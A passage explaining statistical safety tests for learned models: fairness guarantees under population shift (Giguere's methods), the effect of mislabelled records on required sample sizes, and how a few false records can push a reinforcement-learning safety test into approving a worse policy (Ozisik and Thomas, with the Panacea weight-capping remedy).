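The tester usually knows only roughly how the population may change, so Giguere's method accepts a range for each group's share and searches for the combination of shares that gives the highest upper bound. The model passes only if that bound is within the limit.

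Giguere tested the method on the same Brazilian student records and classification task as Thomas and colleagues. He again limited differences between the sexes, but let the racial composition of the student population change. Each racial group's share could range from 70% of its original value to that figure plus 30 percentage points. After training, he chose the permitted composition that made each model behave worst.

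The ordinary Hoeffding and t-test algorithms returned models that were fair in the original population, but after the shift these models were unfair in well over the permitted 5% of runs. The new t-test algorithm consistently returned models that stayed within the limits, though it needed more data and its models were less accurate. The new Hoeffding algorithm never returned a model.

Small groups help explain that result. Under Giguere's rule, a group that makes up 2% of the original population could grow to 31.4%, which gives its members a weight of 15.7. For a yes-or-no harm, this widens the range of weighted outcomes enough to multiply Hoeffding's data requirement by almost 250 and Gaffke's by about 16.

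With only 25 trials at each sample size, even a run without failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, so the results are stronger evidence against the ordinary algorithms than for the new t-test version. The method also assumes the tester knows the original shares exactly. If the tester estimates them from data, even the Hoeffding version loses its strict guarantee unless it also allows for the estimation error.

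Giguere offers another method for cases where the tester can't say which groups will change. It assumes a maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the two populations. In his experiments, this method also kept models within their limits after a shift, but it reduced accuracy further and needed more data. The tester must still choose the maximum, and test data from the original population can't confirm that the real difference will stay below it.

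### Corrupted records

The bounds also assume that every record is correct. If a clerk records one harmful case as harmless, a model that should have failed can pass with 299 apparently harmless cases. When the tester knows that at most a certain number of records are wrong, they can allow for them in the exact bound by counting that many extra harms. Allowing for one wrong record raises the requirement from 299 apparently harmless cases to 473. But if 1% of all harmless labels might be wrong, no sample size can show that the harm rate is below 1%.

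Importance sampling makes the problem worse, because a single record can have a very large weight. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), studied how many false records it takes to make a safety test approve a policy worse than the existing one. They used Hoeffding's inequality to compute lower bounds on performance from 1,500 genuine records in two simulations, one of a small grid world and one of diabetes treatment.

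Adding false records raised the average lower bound above the old policy's performance, and the test went from almost never approving the worse policy to almost always approving it. In both simulations, 49 false records were enough to do this with ordinary importance sampling, and one was enough with weighted importance sampling, which divides the weights by their total. Weighted importance sampling has no strict guarantee even with clean data, because dividing by the total makes the scores depend on one another, but practitioners often prefer it because it needs less data.

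Ozisik and Thomas consider deliberate tampering because it is the worst case, but ordinary faults can have similar effects. They compare the 49 records to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

The proposed remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user specifies the largest possible number of false records and how much they may raise the bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap. In the diabetes simulation with weighted importance sampling, a strict setting raised the number of false records needed from one to 65, while the loosest setting left it at one.

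A lower cap gives more protection but also reduces the estimated performance of good policies, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often. As with truncation, capping is safe for a lower bound on performance but not for an upper bound on harm. Deleting suspicious records is also risky. Ozisik and Thomas note that genuine rare events can look like false ones, and a tester who deletes them may remove the only evidence of a severe harm.
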